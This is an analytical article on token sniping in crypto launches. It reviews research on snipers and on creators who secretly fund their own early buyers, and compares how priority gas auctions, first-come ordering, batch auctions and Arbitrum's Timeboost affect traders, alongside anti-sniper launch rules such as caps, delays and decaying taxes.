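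Tokens the team bought did unusually well for a short time. The curves of 53% of them reached 20 SOL, compared with about 21% for similar tokens without any large team. The team's own money explains little of this, since Gafarov calculates that 51% of these tokens would have reached 20 SOL even without the team's net contribution, assuming everyone else had behaved the same.

The team may have attracted other buyers or been good at spotting tokens that were about to attract them anyway. The first explanation is harder to establish because 26% to 48% of the flagged tokens, depending on the rule Gafarov used to detect large teams, had already reached 20 SOL by the time a third member bought. This team accounted for most of those tokens.

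### Creators who are their own snipers

Nothing suggests that the 126-wallet team works for the creators. Its tokens came from 4,496 different creators, and only 0.03% of them had exchanged SOL with the team's wallets during the recording, about the same share as for comparable tokens. An outside team like this has to guess which launches will attract buyers, whereas a creator who secretly funds the early buyers knows when the token will appear and can have them buy in the block that creates it.

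Creators have a reason to hide such purchases. Pump.fun shows who holds each token and labels the creator's wallet, so a large holding in that wallet may scare buyers away. If the creator splits the same holding among several new wallets, it looks like early interest from strangers.

Pineanalytics looked for these arrangements by identifying wallets that bought a token in its creation block and had previously exchanged SOL directly with its creator. In about a month, it found more than 15,000 such launches, involving 4,600 buying wallets and 10,400 creators. The wallets made a combined profit of over 15,000 SOL, or roughly 1 SOL per launch, and 87% of their purchases were profitable. They fully sold more than half of their positions within a minute and nearly 85% within five minutes.

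These launches were only about 1.75% of pump.fun's total. The method misses creators who send the money through intermediate wallets, and pineanalytics describes one who used chains of five to seven. The method could also include wallets that belong to somebody else, because a payment from the creator doesn't prove common ownership.

Ding, Luo and Xu, in *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, defined sniping more broadly, as any purchase in the five blocks after the one in which the token was created, a window of about two seconds at the time. They assumed that the creator controlled any other wallet that bought in the creation block itself, because Solana has no public mempool where an outsider could have seen the launch coming. They studied 6,000 pump.fun tokens, half launched before President Trump's token appeared on 17 January 2025 and half after. They sampled equal numbers of failed,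 middling and graduated tokens, then weighted the results to match the real proportions.

By these definitions, creators made hidden purchases in 24% of launches and snipers bought in 84%. Both labels are uncertain. pineanalytics found same-block purchases in more than half of launches and thought that some came from bots buying speculatively. If so, the 24% includes some launches where the buyer was an outsider. Ding and colleagues note that some creators spread their hidden purchases over several blocks to avoid detection, and the study counted those wallets as snipers if they bought within two seconds.

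Creators profited on average, making $104 per token without hidden purchases and $161 more with them. Creators who hide purchases may also be better at promoting tokens, so the hidden purchases may not have caused the whole difference. Creators earned about $54 less when snipers were present, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Snipers may take cheap tokens that the creator could otherwise have bought. Pump.fun also gained, because it charged 1% on each purchase and sale.

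Everyone other than the creator lost between $5 and $6 per token on average, and this figure was nearly the same with or without snipers. Snipers may still harm other buyers, because this average includes the snipers themselves. If a sniper takes $100 from late buyers, the group's average stays the same.

Ding and colleagues also checked whether about 2,450 traders, each using a single wallet, had consistently positive or negative returns. Only 182 were consistent winners, while 830 were consistent losers. Of the 84 who had ever sniped a token, 29 were consistent winners and 8 were consistent losers. Snipers in this sample were much more likely than other traders to win consistently, but most were not reliably profitable. The researchers excluded anyone who had traded 1,000 or more tokens, which probably left out the busiest bots.

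Creators were also more likely than snipers to set off the crash. Ding and colleagues looked at the first ten sales after each token's price peak and identified who made the largest. In launches with snipers, the creator made it about 50% of the time and a sniper 15% of the time. When the creator appeared to have hidden purchases, the creator made it 62% of the time and a sniper 4%.

Some creators also manufacture the late demand that early buyers need. About 4% of the tokens had a bot that repeatedly bought and sold the same amount, which moves a token to the top of pump.fun's front page. After such a bot started, the number of traders roughly doubled relative to tokens without one. Creators of these tokens made about $432 more on average. Other traders lost less each, $4.47 instead of $6.37, apparently because the losses were spread over more traders.

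### Do snipers earn their profits?

One defence of sniping is that early buyers take a real risk and help the market find the right price. DL News makes the second point about arbitrage bots, whose competition quickly removes price differences between exchanges. A sniper who recognises a promising token and buys it at once could similarly help correct its price, since the starting price reflects nothing about that token.

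Outsiders do take a real risk. Bots on BSC bought into hundreds of thousands of pools that the creators then emptied, and the 126-wallet team lost money on more than half of its tokens. But taking a risk doesn't by itself make the profit a fair payment for a service. An insurer deserves a premium because it takes on a risk that someone else wants to be rid of. A sniper on a bonding curve takes no such risk from anyone, because the curve would sell tokens to the next buyer, and buy them back, with or without the sniper.

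The evidence on how sniping affects prices is mixed. Gafarov compared launches in which the creator had bought similar amounts and found that the odds of reaching 20 SOL were eight times higher when either of two large groups of outside snipers was present. If all these bots bought blindly, the gap would be hard to explain unless their purchases attracted other people.

Gafarov also found that knowing which groups had bought a token didn't improve predictions of whether it would rise later, once the predictions accounted for how much money was in the curve after a minute. Snipers could still be informed. When price discovery works, informed snipers' purchases move their information into the token's price, so knowing afterwards who bought adds nothing.

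A better test is whether the higher prices last. Tokens bought by the 126-wallet team reached 60 SOL somewhat more often than similar tokens (12.6% against 8.1%), but they graduated at almost the same rate (7.9% against 7.3%). When Gafarov compared tokens by the same creators, however, those the team bought graduated more often (5.1% against 1.9%). Overall, the team's presence is a much better guide to a token's next few minutes than to whether it will last.

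Some other fast buyers show no such skill. One group of 133 wallets regularly bought within five seconds of launch, but fewer than 1% of the tokens it bought reached 20 SOL.

Indiscriminate buying can even make prices less informative. Luo and colleagues describe how copy traders take an early purchase as a sign of quality and buy too, which lets the sniper sell at a higher price. If the sniper bought without assessing the token, the copy traders have acted on a purchase that carries no information about its quality.

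The benefit of finding a price quickly also depends on what the price reflects. A company's shares give a claim on its profits, so an early buyer can be right about them even if nobody else agrees for years. Most tokens on pump.fun have no earnings, so their price depends on how many other people will buy. A trader who predicts that correctly has mostly predicted how much late buyers will pay. Learning this a few seconds sooner helps the sniper, but it's hard to see how it helps late buyers.

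The defence is therefore strongest for outsiders who choose their tokens carefully, though even they seem to identify short-lived demand more than lasting value. It fails for creators who secretly fund their own early buyers, because these creators take much less risk and mislead everyone else about how much demand there is.

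## How the order of trades is decided and what competing for it costs

In the earlier example, a sniper made 3 ETH because it bought first and sold before the late buyers did. Many bots want that position. A priority rule, such as highest fee first or earliest arrival first, determines which of them gets it, and the bots spend money on whatever gives them priority under that rule. Economists use the term rent dissipation for competitors using up the value of a prize in the contest to win it.

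To compare the rules, suppose several equally capable bots want to make the same 2 ETH purchase, and only the first purchase is profitable. The other bots' transactions revert because they set tight price limits. The winner gains 3 ETH before the costs of competing, and the late buyers lose 3 ETH whichever bot wins.

The fee a bot pays is a transfer to the block producer. Money spent on faster cables, or on processing failed transactions, is wasted because it uses up labour, equipment and electricity that could have served another purpose.

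### Highest fee first

On Ethereum and Base, a transaction with a higher priority fee normally goes first, so bots compete by offering higher fees. If one of two bots offers 1 ETH, the other can offer slightly more and still make nearly 2 ETH. The bidding continues until the fee is close to 3 ETH, so the block producer receives almost the whole prize and the winning bot keeps almost nothing. The late buyers still lose 3 ETH. Little is wasted except the block space and computing used by the losing bot's failed transaction.

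*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documents nine months of real contests like this on Ethereum and calls them priority gas auctions. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum measures the computation a transaction uses. Bots could see each other's bids because pending transactions were public, and they could respond by replacing their own transactions with higher-paying versions until the next block came out.

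In November 2018, a trader apparently misplaced a decimal point and offered ten times the market price for an obscure token. Whoever bought the token at the normal price and sold it to this trader would make about 0.79 ETH, then worth $267. Two bots competed for this profit, opening with bids of around 25 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of gas and outbidding each other dozens of times. The winning bid, made after about five seconds, was 134 gwei. The winner paid a fee of about 0.015 ETH, or $5, and kept the rest. The loser's transaction went into the same block but failed, and still cost its owner roughly 0.0045 ETH.

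The bots kept bidding for about eight more seconds, up to 8,856 gwei. At that price, the winner's transaction would have cost about 1 ETH, which was more than the trade was worth. Bidding that high can still be rational, because a loser also pays part of its last bid, so a bot about to lose can sometimes lose less by overbidding and winning.

The winner of that contest kept far more than theory suggests for two equal bots, as winners commonly did. In 138,948 arbitrage trades, the bot's median profit was 65% of the trade's revenue. Most had only one bidder, but even in contested trades, winners kept more than half of the revenue on average. These figures exclude what bots spent on failed attempts, so true profits were lower.

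Daian and colleagues think the bots were quietly cooperating. Over time, most of them settled on raising their bids by 12.5%, the smallest increase that the most common Ethereum software accepted, or by 15%. Blocks came at random times in that period, so two bots that took turns making small raises would each win some of the contests cheaply. If one broke the pattern, the other could punish it by raising bids until they used up the whole profit. The researchers prove that this arrangement can be stable without explicit agreement, though they don't claim that the bots followed it exactly.

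The same bots would have earned less with sealed bids, because if each could bid only once, without seeing the other's bid, both would offer nearly the full value of the opportunity. Daian and colleagues expected sealed bids to become normal once Ethereum produced blocks on a predictable schedule, which it now does.

Shortening the auction has the opposite effect. In July 2025, Base began fixing the order of transactions every 200 milliseconds instead of every two seconds. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) compares 3,032 arbitrage bots with 8,053 other accounts that had been similarly active, and estimates that the change cut the bots' priority fees by 59%. In the paper's model, the winning fee is a floor plus a premium for beating rivals, and the premium shrinks in a shorter auction because fewer rivals arrive in time. In the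 sniping example, a lower fee would let the winning bot keep more of the 3 ETH, but the late buyers would still get none of it.

Shorter auctions also give faster bots back some of their advantage. Anchuri and colleagues found cases where a bot offered a higher fee but lost to one whose transaction had landed earlier. These made up at most 1.9% to 2.7% of contested opportunities by value, so on Base the fee still matters much more than arrival time. If the rounds kept getting shorter, arrival time would gradually replace the fee in deciding the order of trades.

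### First come, first served

Some platforms execute transactions in the order they arrive. An operator can improve a bot's chances of being first by running it on a computer closer to the sequencer, but messages to a blockchain pass through several relays with unpredictable delays. Bots therefore often send many copies of the same transaction to make it more likely that one arrives first. The other copies revert, and the bot pays a fee for each.

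*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) models this as a lottery. Each copy has its own random delay, so every copy is equally likely to arrive first. A bot that sends k of the K total copies therefore has a k/K chance of winning.

Let V be the prize, n the number of equal bots and c the cost of a copy. Each bot adds copies until one more would cost as much as it adds to the bot's expected winnings. When all the bots do this, each sends V(n − 1)/(n²c) copies. Multiplying by n bots and by the cost c gives the total they spend:

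total spending = V × (n − 1) / n

With a prize of 3 ETH, the results are as follows.

| Number of bots | Each bot spends (ETH) | All bots spend (ETH) | Each bot's expected profit (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.97 | 0.0003 |

When each copy costs more, the bots send fewer copies but spend the same total. If a copy costs 0.001 ETH, ten bots competing for one trade send 2,700 copies between them and spend 2.7 ETH. If it costs 0.01 ETH, they send 270 copies and still spend 2.7 ETH.

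When a hundred bots compete, sniping looks very unprofitable, but late buyers lose as much as they do with fewer bots. Low average profits among snipers are therefore weak evidence that sniping does little harm.

The share of the 2.7 ETH that is waste depends on what the bots spent it on. In Capponi and Zhu's blockchain model, the fees for failed copies go to the platform, so most of the sum is a transfer. The waste is the computing and block space that the copies use, plus any delay or higher fees that congestion imposes on other people. If the bots had spent the 2.7 ETH on faster equipment, nearly all of it would be waste.

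The formula also assumes equally capable bots and a constant cost per copy. If one bot is much better than the others, the other bots' operators have less reason to compete, and total spending falls. Spending also falls if each further gain in speed costs more than the last, which seems likely for hardware.

These races happen on fee-based chains too. When two transactions offer the same fee, the sequencer commonly puts the earlier one first. For some kinds of arbitrage, bots offer no priority fee and send repeated attempts, most of which fail. Capponi and Zhu cite a 2025 study by Solmaz and colleagues, who found that these attempts accounted for up to half of all gas fees on some networks, including Base and Optimism.

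### The same race on stock exchanges

Most stock exchanges rank orders by price and then by time of arrival, which leads to the race for outdated offers described earlier. Budish, Cramton and Shim regard this race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. Every firm would be better off if none of them paid for extra speed, but a firm that stays slow while its rivals speed up keeps losing money on its outdated offers, so they all pay. They pass the cost on to ordinary investors by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell.

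Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange using the exchange's message records, which include the failed orders that ordinary trading data leave out. According to Capponi and Zhu, the study found about one race per minute for each FTSE 100 stock. The races lasted microseconds, and Aldridge describes their share of trading volume as substantial.

That is good evidence that the races are common, but it doesn't show how much firms spend on winning them, because firms keep their investments in speed private. On a stock exchange, a failed order usually costs nothing to send, and firms spend their money on equipment and fast connections. Even there, part of the spending is a transfer to the exchanges, which charge firms to keep servers in or near their data centres. Capponi and Zhu point out that this income gives exchanges a reason to resist reforms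 that would make speed less valuable.

Fast trading has also brought benefits. Aldridge cites early research in which algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quotes more informative. This doesn't contradict Budish and colleagues, because replacing a person with a program can make a market much cheaper to use, while making the program a few microseconds faster may only change which firm gets the trade.

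### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect orders during each interval without showing them to other traders, then execute all the matching trades at the single price where supply equals demand.

Suppose a firm has offered a share at £10.00 and news makes it worth £10.10. In continuous trading, the fastest buyer gets it for £10.00. In a batch auction, everyone who sees the news before the interval ends can bid, and competition pushes the price up to about £10.10, so the firm receives the extra 10p. In a fee auction, that money would go to the block producer.

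A firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals still has an advantage, but only when news breaks in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, that happens about one time in a thousand, so paying for the extra speed is much less worthwhile.

In the pool example, if the sniper's 2 ETH and the late buyers' 8 ETH went into one batch, everyone would pay the same price and the sniper would get 100,000 tokens instead of 166,667. It could still make a profit of 1.33 ETH by selling before the others. If all the sales also went through in one batch, the sniper would get back its 2 ETH and the late buyers their 8 ETH.

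Batching trades protects only buyers in the same batch as the sniper. Someone who hears about the token ten minutes later will still pay more, a particular problem for batch sales of new tokens.

Purchases in the same block get different prices depending on their order, so blockchains don't run batch auctions in Budish and colleagues' sense, even though they collect transactions into blocks. Aldridge sees the profits from this ordering as an institutionalised form of the front-running that batch auctions are supposed to remove.

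The main objection to batch auctions is that they delay price discovery, because no one can trade between auctions. Aldridge cites a 2017 model by Du and Zhu in which the best trading frequency depends on how news arrives. Auctions should match the schedule of news that comes at set times, but should be much more frequent than news that comes at random, as most news does.

Some real-world evidence comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which ran batch auctions for years and shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Aldridge reports that the effect on price efficiency was mixed, though overall market quality improved. In 2020, the exchange switched to continuous trading. Lee and colleagues (2026) found that shares of small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and more efficiently priced, while the price efficiency of large companies' shares changed little.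 Faster traders got a larger share of the benefit, while individuals who traded the smaller companies' shares lost more.

So the switch probably improved prices but left some small investors worse off. It's weak evidence against Budish and colleagues' proposal, because a five-second interval is fifty times as long as a tenth of a second. Aldridge's own simulation has a similar limitation. In it, a conventional exchange produces 52% more total benefit for traders than a batch auction, partly because batching makes even the most urgent traders wait. The harm from waiting would presumably be much smaller with very short intervals.

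European exchanges already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions took their price from another market, so the auctions contributed little to finding prices. But traders had a continuous price to copy, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if every exchange used periodic auctions instead.

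The American exchange IEX tried a less drastic reform. It delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to adjust some existing orders before a fast trader can take them at an old price. (Capponi and Zhu mistakenly give the delay as 350 milliseconds.) Every incoming order waits equally long, so the fastest trader still arrives first.

### Selling a head start

A platform can also keep the first-come, first-served rule and sell a time advantage. Arbitrum, another layer-2 chain built on Ethereum, began doing this on 17 April 2025 with a time-priority auction called Timeboost. Every minute, traders submit sealed bids to use an express lane during the following minute. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or a minimum price if nobody else bids enough. The sequencer executes the winner's transactions as they arrive and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds.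 The money goes to the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the chain.

If the head start guaranteed the 3 ETH prize, two equal bots would each bid nearly 3 ETH for the head start, and the winner would pay its bid to the DAO. The late buyers would be no better off than under the other rules, but the bots would have no reason to send hundreds of copies, because the auction would already have settled who goes first.

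In practice, a head start of 200 milliseconds improves the winner's chances but doesn't guarantee success. In Capponi and Zhu's model, which allows for this, the auction winner puts more effort into the race than before because that effort is more likely to succeed. The losers cut back by more than the winner adds, so total effort falls. The platform's income rises because the auction payments exceed the fees it no longer collects on failed copies.

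Bidders must also value the lane before they know what will happen during their minute. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared bids in August 2025 with the winners' estimated profits. The correlation was about 0.3 for the two main bidders, but rose above 0.8 over 30-minute periods. Bidders could evidently tell when the market was generally active, but not which minute would be profitable.

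The two main bidders, the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, paid about $579,000 that month. Their estimated trading profits before that payment were about $1.07 million, or $2.14 million excluding losing trades, which may have served other purposes. By these estimates, the DAO received between 27% and 54% of the lane's value. The researchers warn that their method probably overstates the profits, which would make the DAO's true share higher.

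These firms mostly used the lane to exploit price differences between Arbitrum and centralised exchanges such as Binance, so the results reveal little about token sniping. They do show how traders respond when a platform sells speed.

### Did Timeboost reduce the waste?

Two studies of Timeboost seem to reach opposite conclusions. Capponi and Zhu conclude that it turned wasteful racing into revenue. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025, with data to April 2026) that it failed to reduce spam or broaden participation.

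| | Capponi and Zhu | Messias and Ferreira Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered after launch | Two months | Twelve months |
| Comparison | Arbitrum before launch, and four other chains | Arbitrum before launch |
| Measure of waste | Identical transactions sent within two seconds | Transactions that reverted |
| Finding on waste | Down by 0.70 standard deviations | 30.49% of express-lane transactions reverted |
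| Finding on revenue | Up by 0.71 standard deviations | Auction prices collapsed from February 2026 |

Capponi and Zhu compared the change in repeated transactions on Arbitrum with the change on Optimism, Polygon, Base and Avalanche, using the two months before and after the auction's launch. They counted a transaction as repeated if the same sender had sent an identical one within about the previous two seconds. Repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by 0.70 standard deviations relative to the other chains, and a separate analysis of Arbitrum alone implies a fall of between 36% and 44%. The comparison with other chains makes it less likely that a change in the whole crypto market was responsible. But Arbitrum was the only one of the five chains to adopt the auction, so anything else that changed there that spring could have affected the result.

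Their revenue measure adds the auction payments to the fees from failed repeats. Arbitrum had no auction before April 2025, so some increase was expected. The result shows that the new payments more than made up for the lost fees.

Messias and Ferreira Torres studied 494,608 auctions and 48.5 million express-lane transactions. Nearly a third of those transactions failed, but the lane carried only 4.5% of Arbitrum's transactions, so these failures made up 1.38% of the chain's total. The share of all Arbitrum transactions that reverted fell from 13.83% before the lane's launch to 12.61% after it.

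Both findings can therefore be true. Fewer bots sent duplicate transactions through the ordinary queue, while the firms in the express lane made many attempts that failed. An express-lane transaction can fail without being a duplicate, for instance because a price moved before it arrived. Messias and Ferreira Torres argue that Timeboost moved spam from the ordinary queue to the express lane. Their figures suggest that some of it also disappeared, but a before-and-after comparison alone can't show that Timeboost was the cause.

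The concentration of auction wins is harder to dispute. Three bidders, Selini Capital, Wintermute and a reseller named Kairos, won 99.74% of the auctions. This is consistent with Capponi and Zhu's results, which concern the total amount of racing, not who wins. But their model assumes that traders are equal and bid against each other every time. If there are only two serious bidders, revenue depends on both continuing to compete, and in February 2026 they largely stopped.

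### How the auction lost its bidders

Kairos buys the express lane for a minute and resells access, usually in rounds of about a tenth of a second. It also offers a separate service, paid for outside the blockchain, to traders who exploit price differences with centralised exchanges.

*Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 12 February, Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding seriously and began using the lane through Kairos. Over the following six days, Kairos won 99.6% of the auctions. It mostly bid a fixed 0.004 ETH and paid little more than the minimum of 0.001 ETH.

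There was so little competition that one unidentified bidder could change the price almost alone. It began bidding on 17 February and soon settled on bids just below Kairos's usual one. It won only 13 auctions but made the second-highest bid in 1,238, which forced Kairos to pay much more.

Arbitrum responded on 18 February by raising the minimum bid to 0.0075 ETH. Only 194 of roughly 10,000 auctions received a bid in the following week, and Arbitrum then restored the old minimum. Wintermute and Selini began bidding regularly again, but mostly close to the minimum. The winner now typically paid 14.8% of its own bid, down from 62.7% in early February.

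Reselling could have put the lane to better use, because a reseller can give each moment to whoever values it most, whereas the auction gives one trader a whole minute. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that the winner used the lane in only about 11% of blocks on average. If resale had improved this, we would expect more traders and higher total profits, but Mamageishvili and colleagues found mostly the same traders and broadly similar profits, while the DAO's revenue fell. They conclude that weaker competition is the best explanation, though they saw no evidence of an explicit agreement. They also couldn't see what the firms paid Kairos, so they don't know who kept the money that the DAO lost.

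Resale also brought back some of the racing. About 41% of Kairos's express-lane transactions failed, the highest rate among the main users. Messias and Ferreira Torres re-ran six transactions that Kairos had submitted for the same block. Four had originally failed, but each of the six succeeded when run alone. Kairos had apparently sold priority to several traders without checking whether their trades conflicted.

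Blockworks' *Arbitrum’s Timeboost goes live, generates $2,491 in DAO revenue on day 1* reported that before the launch, Entropy Advisors, a firm that advises the DAO, had estimated a $30 million revenue opportunity. The auction raised about $7.1 million in its first year, by Messias and Ferreira Torres's count. Their data end just before 27 April 2026, when Arbitrum began recalculating the minimum price every minute, as Offchain Labs' *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026) explains, so their figures don't show whether the change helped.

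The company soon proposed closing Timeboost and ordering transactions by fee in rounds of 125 milliseconds (Offchain Labs, 2026, *Transition Arbitrum One ordering policy to Priority Gas Auctions*). Transactions that miss a round would move up the queue in the next one, so that people who pay no priority fee don't wait indefinitely. The company argued that few traders had been willing to build special software to bid in advance for each minute, and that colluding is harder when every transaction is a separate contest. In the discussion of the proposal, a small trader said that better software wouldn't have helped, because Wintermute could use so much more capital during a minute that a smaller firm could never afford to outbid it.

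Entropy supported the change. It estimated in March 2026 that Timeboost captured only 1.74% of the revenue from arbitrage completed within single transactions on Arbitrum, compared with 7.34% for Base's priority fees and 28.83% for Ethereum's auction among block builders. The comparison makes Timeboost look worse than it is, because its users mostly practised a different kind of arbitrage. Even on Ethereum, by this estimate, traders kept most of the revenue, whereas in the textbook contest equal bots bid away the whole prize.

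According to Anchuri and colleagues, the DAO approved the switch in September 2026 and left Offchain Labs to activate it after testing. All three researchers work for Offchain Labs, which could bias their results on fee auctions, but those results don't obviously favor their employer. If short rounds cut fees on Base by more than half, they may also limit what Arbitrum can earn.

### Hiding orders until it is too late to react

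None of the four rules determines who can see an order before it executes. In the early years of Ethereum's public mempool, bots could copy each other's strategies and bid against each other openly. Mancino and Sevim describe how this filled blocks with failed transactions and raised fees for everyone else. Much of the bidding later moved to private channels to block producers, where researchers see less of it. A block producer can leave out the losing bids, so the losers often pay nothing and fewer failed transactions take up space.

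A private order is hidden from the public but not from whoever receives it, so the trader still has to trust the recipient. Arbitrum's sequencer keeps pending transactions private, which Offchain Labs says makes sandwich attacks and front-running impossible. Capponi and Zhu cite research from 2026 that found almost no sandwich attacks on layer-2 chains, which supports the claim with respect to outsiders. The claim also depends on the sequencer's operator not misusing or sharing pending transactions.

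Encryption could remove the need for that trust. In one design, threshold encryption, traders submit encrypted transactions, and each computer in a group holds a piece of the key. Enough of them combine their pieces to read the transactions only after the order is final. Messias and Ferreira Torres list several such schemes, and others in which many computers must agree on the order in which transactions arrived. They note that these approaches often add complexity and delay, or need several sequencers where most layer-2 chains have one. For now, whoever produces the blocks on Ethereum, Base or Solana can normally read the transactions before ordering them.

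Encrypting pending transactions would be much better at stopping front-running than sniping. It would hide a pending purchase from a sandwich attacker, and it would hide the transaction that opens a new pool, so a bot couldn't read it and buy in the same block. But the pool becomes public as soon as the block does, and the fastest bot could still be first in the next block. A bot that expected a launch could also send purchases blindly and accept that most would fail, much as arbitrage bots already do on chains where they can't see pending orders.

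## Launch rules meant to stop snipers

The rules for ordering trades mostly decide who ends up with the sniper's 3 ETH. A token's creator or launch platform can also try to shrink that gain by changing the terms of the initial sale. Some creators write limits into the token's own program, a practice Cernera and colleagues were already examining in 2023. Others use a launchpad whose pools apply the limits.

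Most launch rules interfere with the sniper's purchase. Few do anything about its later sale.

### Purchase caps and blocklists

A cap limits how many tokens one wallet can buy at once or hold in total. Suppose the example token limits each wallet to 0.5% of the supply, or 5,000 tokens, for the first few minutes. A sniper with one wallet can then spend only about 0.05 ETH, and its profit falls from 3 ETH to about 0.11 ETH.

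But wallets are free to create, so a sniper with 34 of them can still buy its original 166,667 tokens and make the full 3 ETH, minus some extra transaction fees. The group of 126 wallets that Gafarov found on pump.fun could hold 63% of the supply under this cap. Gafarov also cites a Solana dataset in which coordinated accounts hold more than a third of a token's supply on average.

Creators can do the same. *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (2026) simulates a creator with 250 SOL who keeps 20 and sends 1 to 3 SOL to each of many new wallets, some of which buy at launch. That budget would fund about 115 wallets. The researchers didn't estimate these numbers from real launches, so the simulation shows how the method works but not how common it is.

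A platform could cap groups of wallets instead, but it would have to identify the groups before they buy. When Gafarov linked wallets only by the tokens they had both bought, they merged into one giant cluster. Linking them by shared funding and transfers produced more useful groups, but a new wallet may have no such history.

Blocklists have the same weakness. They stop particular addresses from trading, but a sniper can always use one that isn't listed yet. However, a blocklist is one of the few rules that can stop a sniper from selling, because the creator can add the sniper's wallet after it has bought.

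A cap also limits honest buyers. The person who wanted to spend 0.1 ETH when the pool opened could spend only half of that. A bigger problem is that buyers have to trust whoever controls the rule. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) describes a creator who set a generous limit on trade size while people were buying, then cut it to 1. The creator of another token, Connective, switched off trading for everyone else. *CRPWarner* (2024) describes programs that let the owner freeze individual accounts.

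Anyone who reads such a program can see that the owner has this power, but not how the owner will use it. A cap that expires automatically and can't be changed by anyone would be much safer. In Dedaub's scan from late November 2026, the owner could still change the limit in about two-thirds of the tokens that capped trade size.

### Delays and early access

Clanker, a launchpad that runs mainly on Base, creates pools on the exchange Uniswap and attaches extra rules to them. One option in Clanker's *Mev Modules* forbids trading for two blocks after a pool's creation. This prevents snipers from buying in the block that creates the pool, but they can all still aim for the first block in which trading is allowed.

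Since Base shortened its blocks, the delay has also fallen from four seconds to 0.4 seconds, unless Clanker has adjusted the setting. An hour's delay would give people time to hear about the token, but the opening time would be published, and bots can time their orders to it far more precisely than people can.

Some platforms let selected people buy before anyone else. The *Anti Sniper Suite* from Meteora, a Solana exchange, includes an "Alpha Vault" that lets supporters buy before a pool opens. Farcaster, a social network, describes a similar option for Clanker tokens, in which participants combine their ETH to make the first purchase together. The creator can limit participation to an approved list.

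A joint purchase keeps the sniper from buying first, but it puts the group in the sniper's position, and late buyers lose just as much if the group sells before they do. Farcaster's version also accepts contributions first come, first served, so without an approved list, snipers could race to get into the joint purchase instead.

### Taxes that start high and fall

A launch tax takes part of each early purchase before the money reaches the pool. Clanker recommends a fee that starts at 80% and falls to 5% over 30 seconds. In Meteora's newer pools, the default fee starts at 50% and falls to 0.25% over two hours, according to its *What's Fee Time Scheduler?*

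Virtuals, a launchpad for tokens linked to AI agents, went further with its "Unicorn" launches. Their tax starts at 99% and falls by one percentage point a minute to 1%, according to Blockworks' *Virtuals*. Virtuals has since introduced four other launch formats, according to LeoDex's *Virtuals Protocol launches four modular token options for founders*, so the tax may not apply to its newer tokens.

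| Launch tax | At the start | After 15 seconds | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clanker, recommended setting | 80% | About 24% | Normal fee |
| Meteora, default for newer pools | 50% | About 49% | 32% |
| Virtuals, Unicorn launches | 99% | 99% | 89% |

Other platforms concentrate on the first moments of a launch. The launchpad Heaven uses a tax that disappears within six seconds, according to Blockworks' *How Solana is cutting MEV snipers out of token launches*. Vasileva reported in *Four.meme boosts defenses against bot trading with sliding fee experiment* that Four.meme, a launchpad on BNB Smart Chain, introduced an experimental "X Mode" with a 100% fee in the first block.

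Suppose the sniper in the example pays an 80% tax, and the late buyers arrive after the tax has ended. Only 0.4 of the sniper's 2 ETH reaches the pool, where it buys 38,462 tokens. After the late buyers have spent their 8 ETH, the sniper can sell those tokens for about 1.22 ETH, 0.78 ETH less than it paid. The results for other tax rates follow.

| Tax on the sniper's 2 ETH | Sniper's result (ETH) | Tax collected (ETH) | Late buyers' result (ETH) |
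|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |
| 50% | +0.80 | 1.00 | −1.80 |
| 66% | −0.01 | 1.32 | −1.31 |
| 80% | −0.78 | 1.60 | −0.82 |

Even at 80%, the late buyers lose money if the sniper buys anyway, but they break even as a group if the sniper expects to lose money and stays away.

A percentage tax has an advantage over a cap because splitting a purchase among many wallets doesn't reduce it. (Splitting does defeat the version in Meteora's older documentation, where the rate rises with the size of the purchase.) But the tax deters snipers least at the most popular launches. In the example, the sniper profits even after paying 80% if late buyers spend more than about 13.4 ETH.

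One such launch was the JESSE token, which Jesse Pollak, the head of Base, created in November 2025. DL News reports that one sniper spent $190,000 on tokens and more than $44,000 on transaction fees, then sold for $860,000 fifteen minutes later. If demand had been the same, a tax would have needed to take at least about 73% of the purchase to remove that profit. Clanker's starting rate would have been high enough, but Meteora's default would not.

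The simplest way around a launch tax is to wait. If most people hear about a token ten minutes after launch, a bot can let a 30-second tax run out and still buy before them. The documentation for Nano, a sniping tool, describes a setting for waiting out the tax.

Waiting is risky when other bots are waiting too, because each has a reason to buy slightly before the rest. In the example, a sniper breaks even at a tax of about 66%, which Clanker's schedule reaches after roughly three seconds. Equal bots that all expected 8 ETH of late demand would compete to buy at about that point, and the winner would lose nearly all of its gain to the tax. The late buyers would lose about 1.3 ETH instead of 3.

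A tax that lasts longer is harder for snipers to wait out, but more honest buyers pay it too. Someone who buys ten minutes after a pool opens under Meteora's default pays a 32% fee, so the price must rise by 47% before she breaks even. Meteora also offers a fee that falls as the token's price rises, rather than over time. Somebody still has to buy at the high rate first, and it could easily be a newcomer who hasn't noticed the fee.

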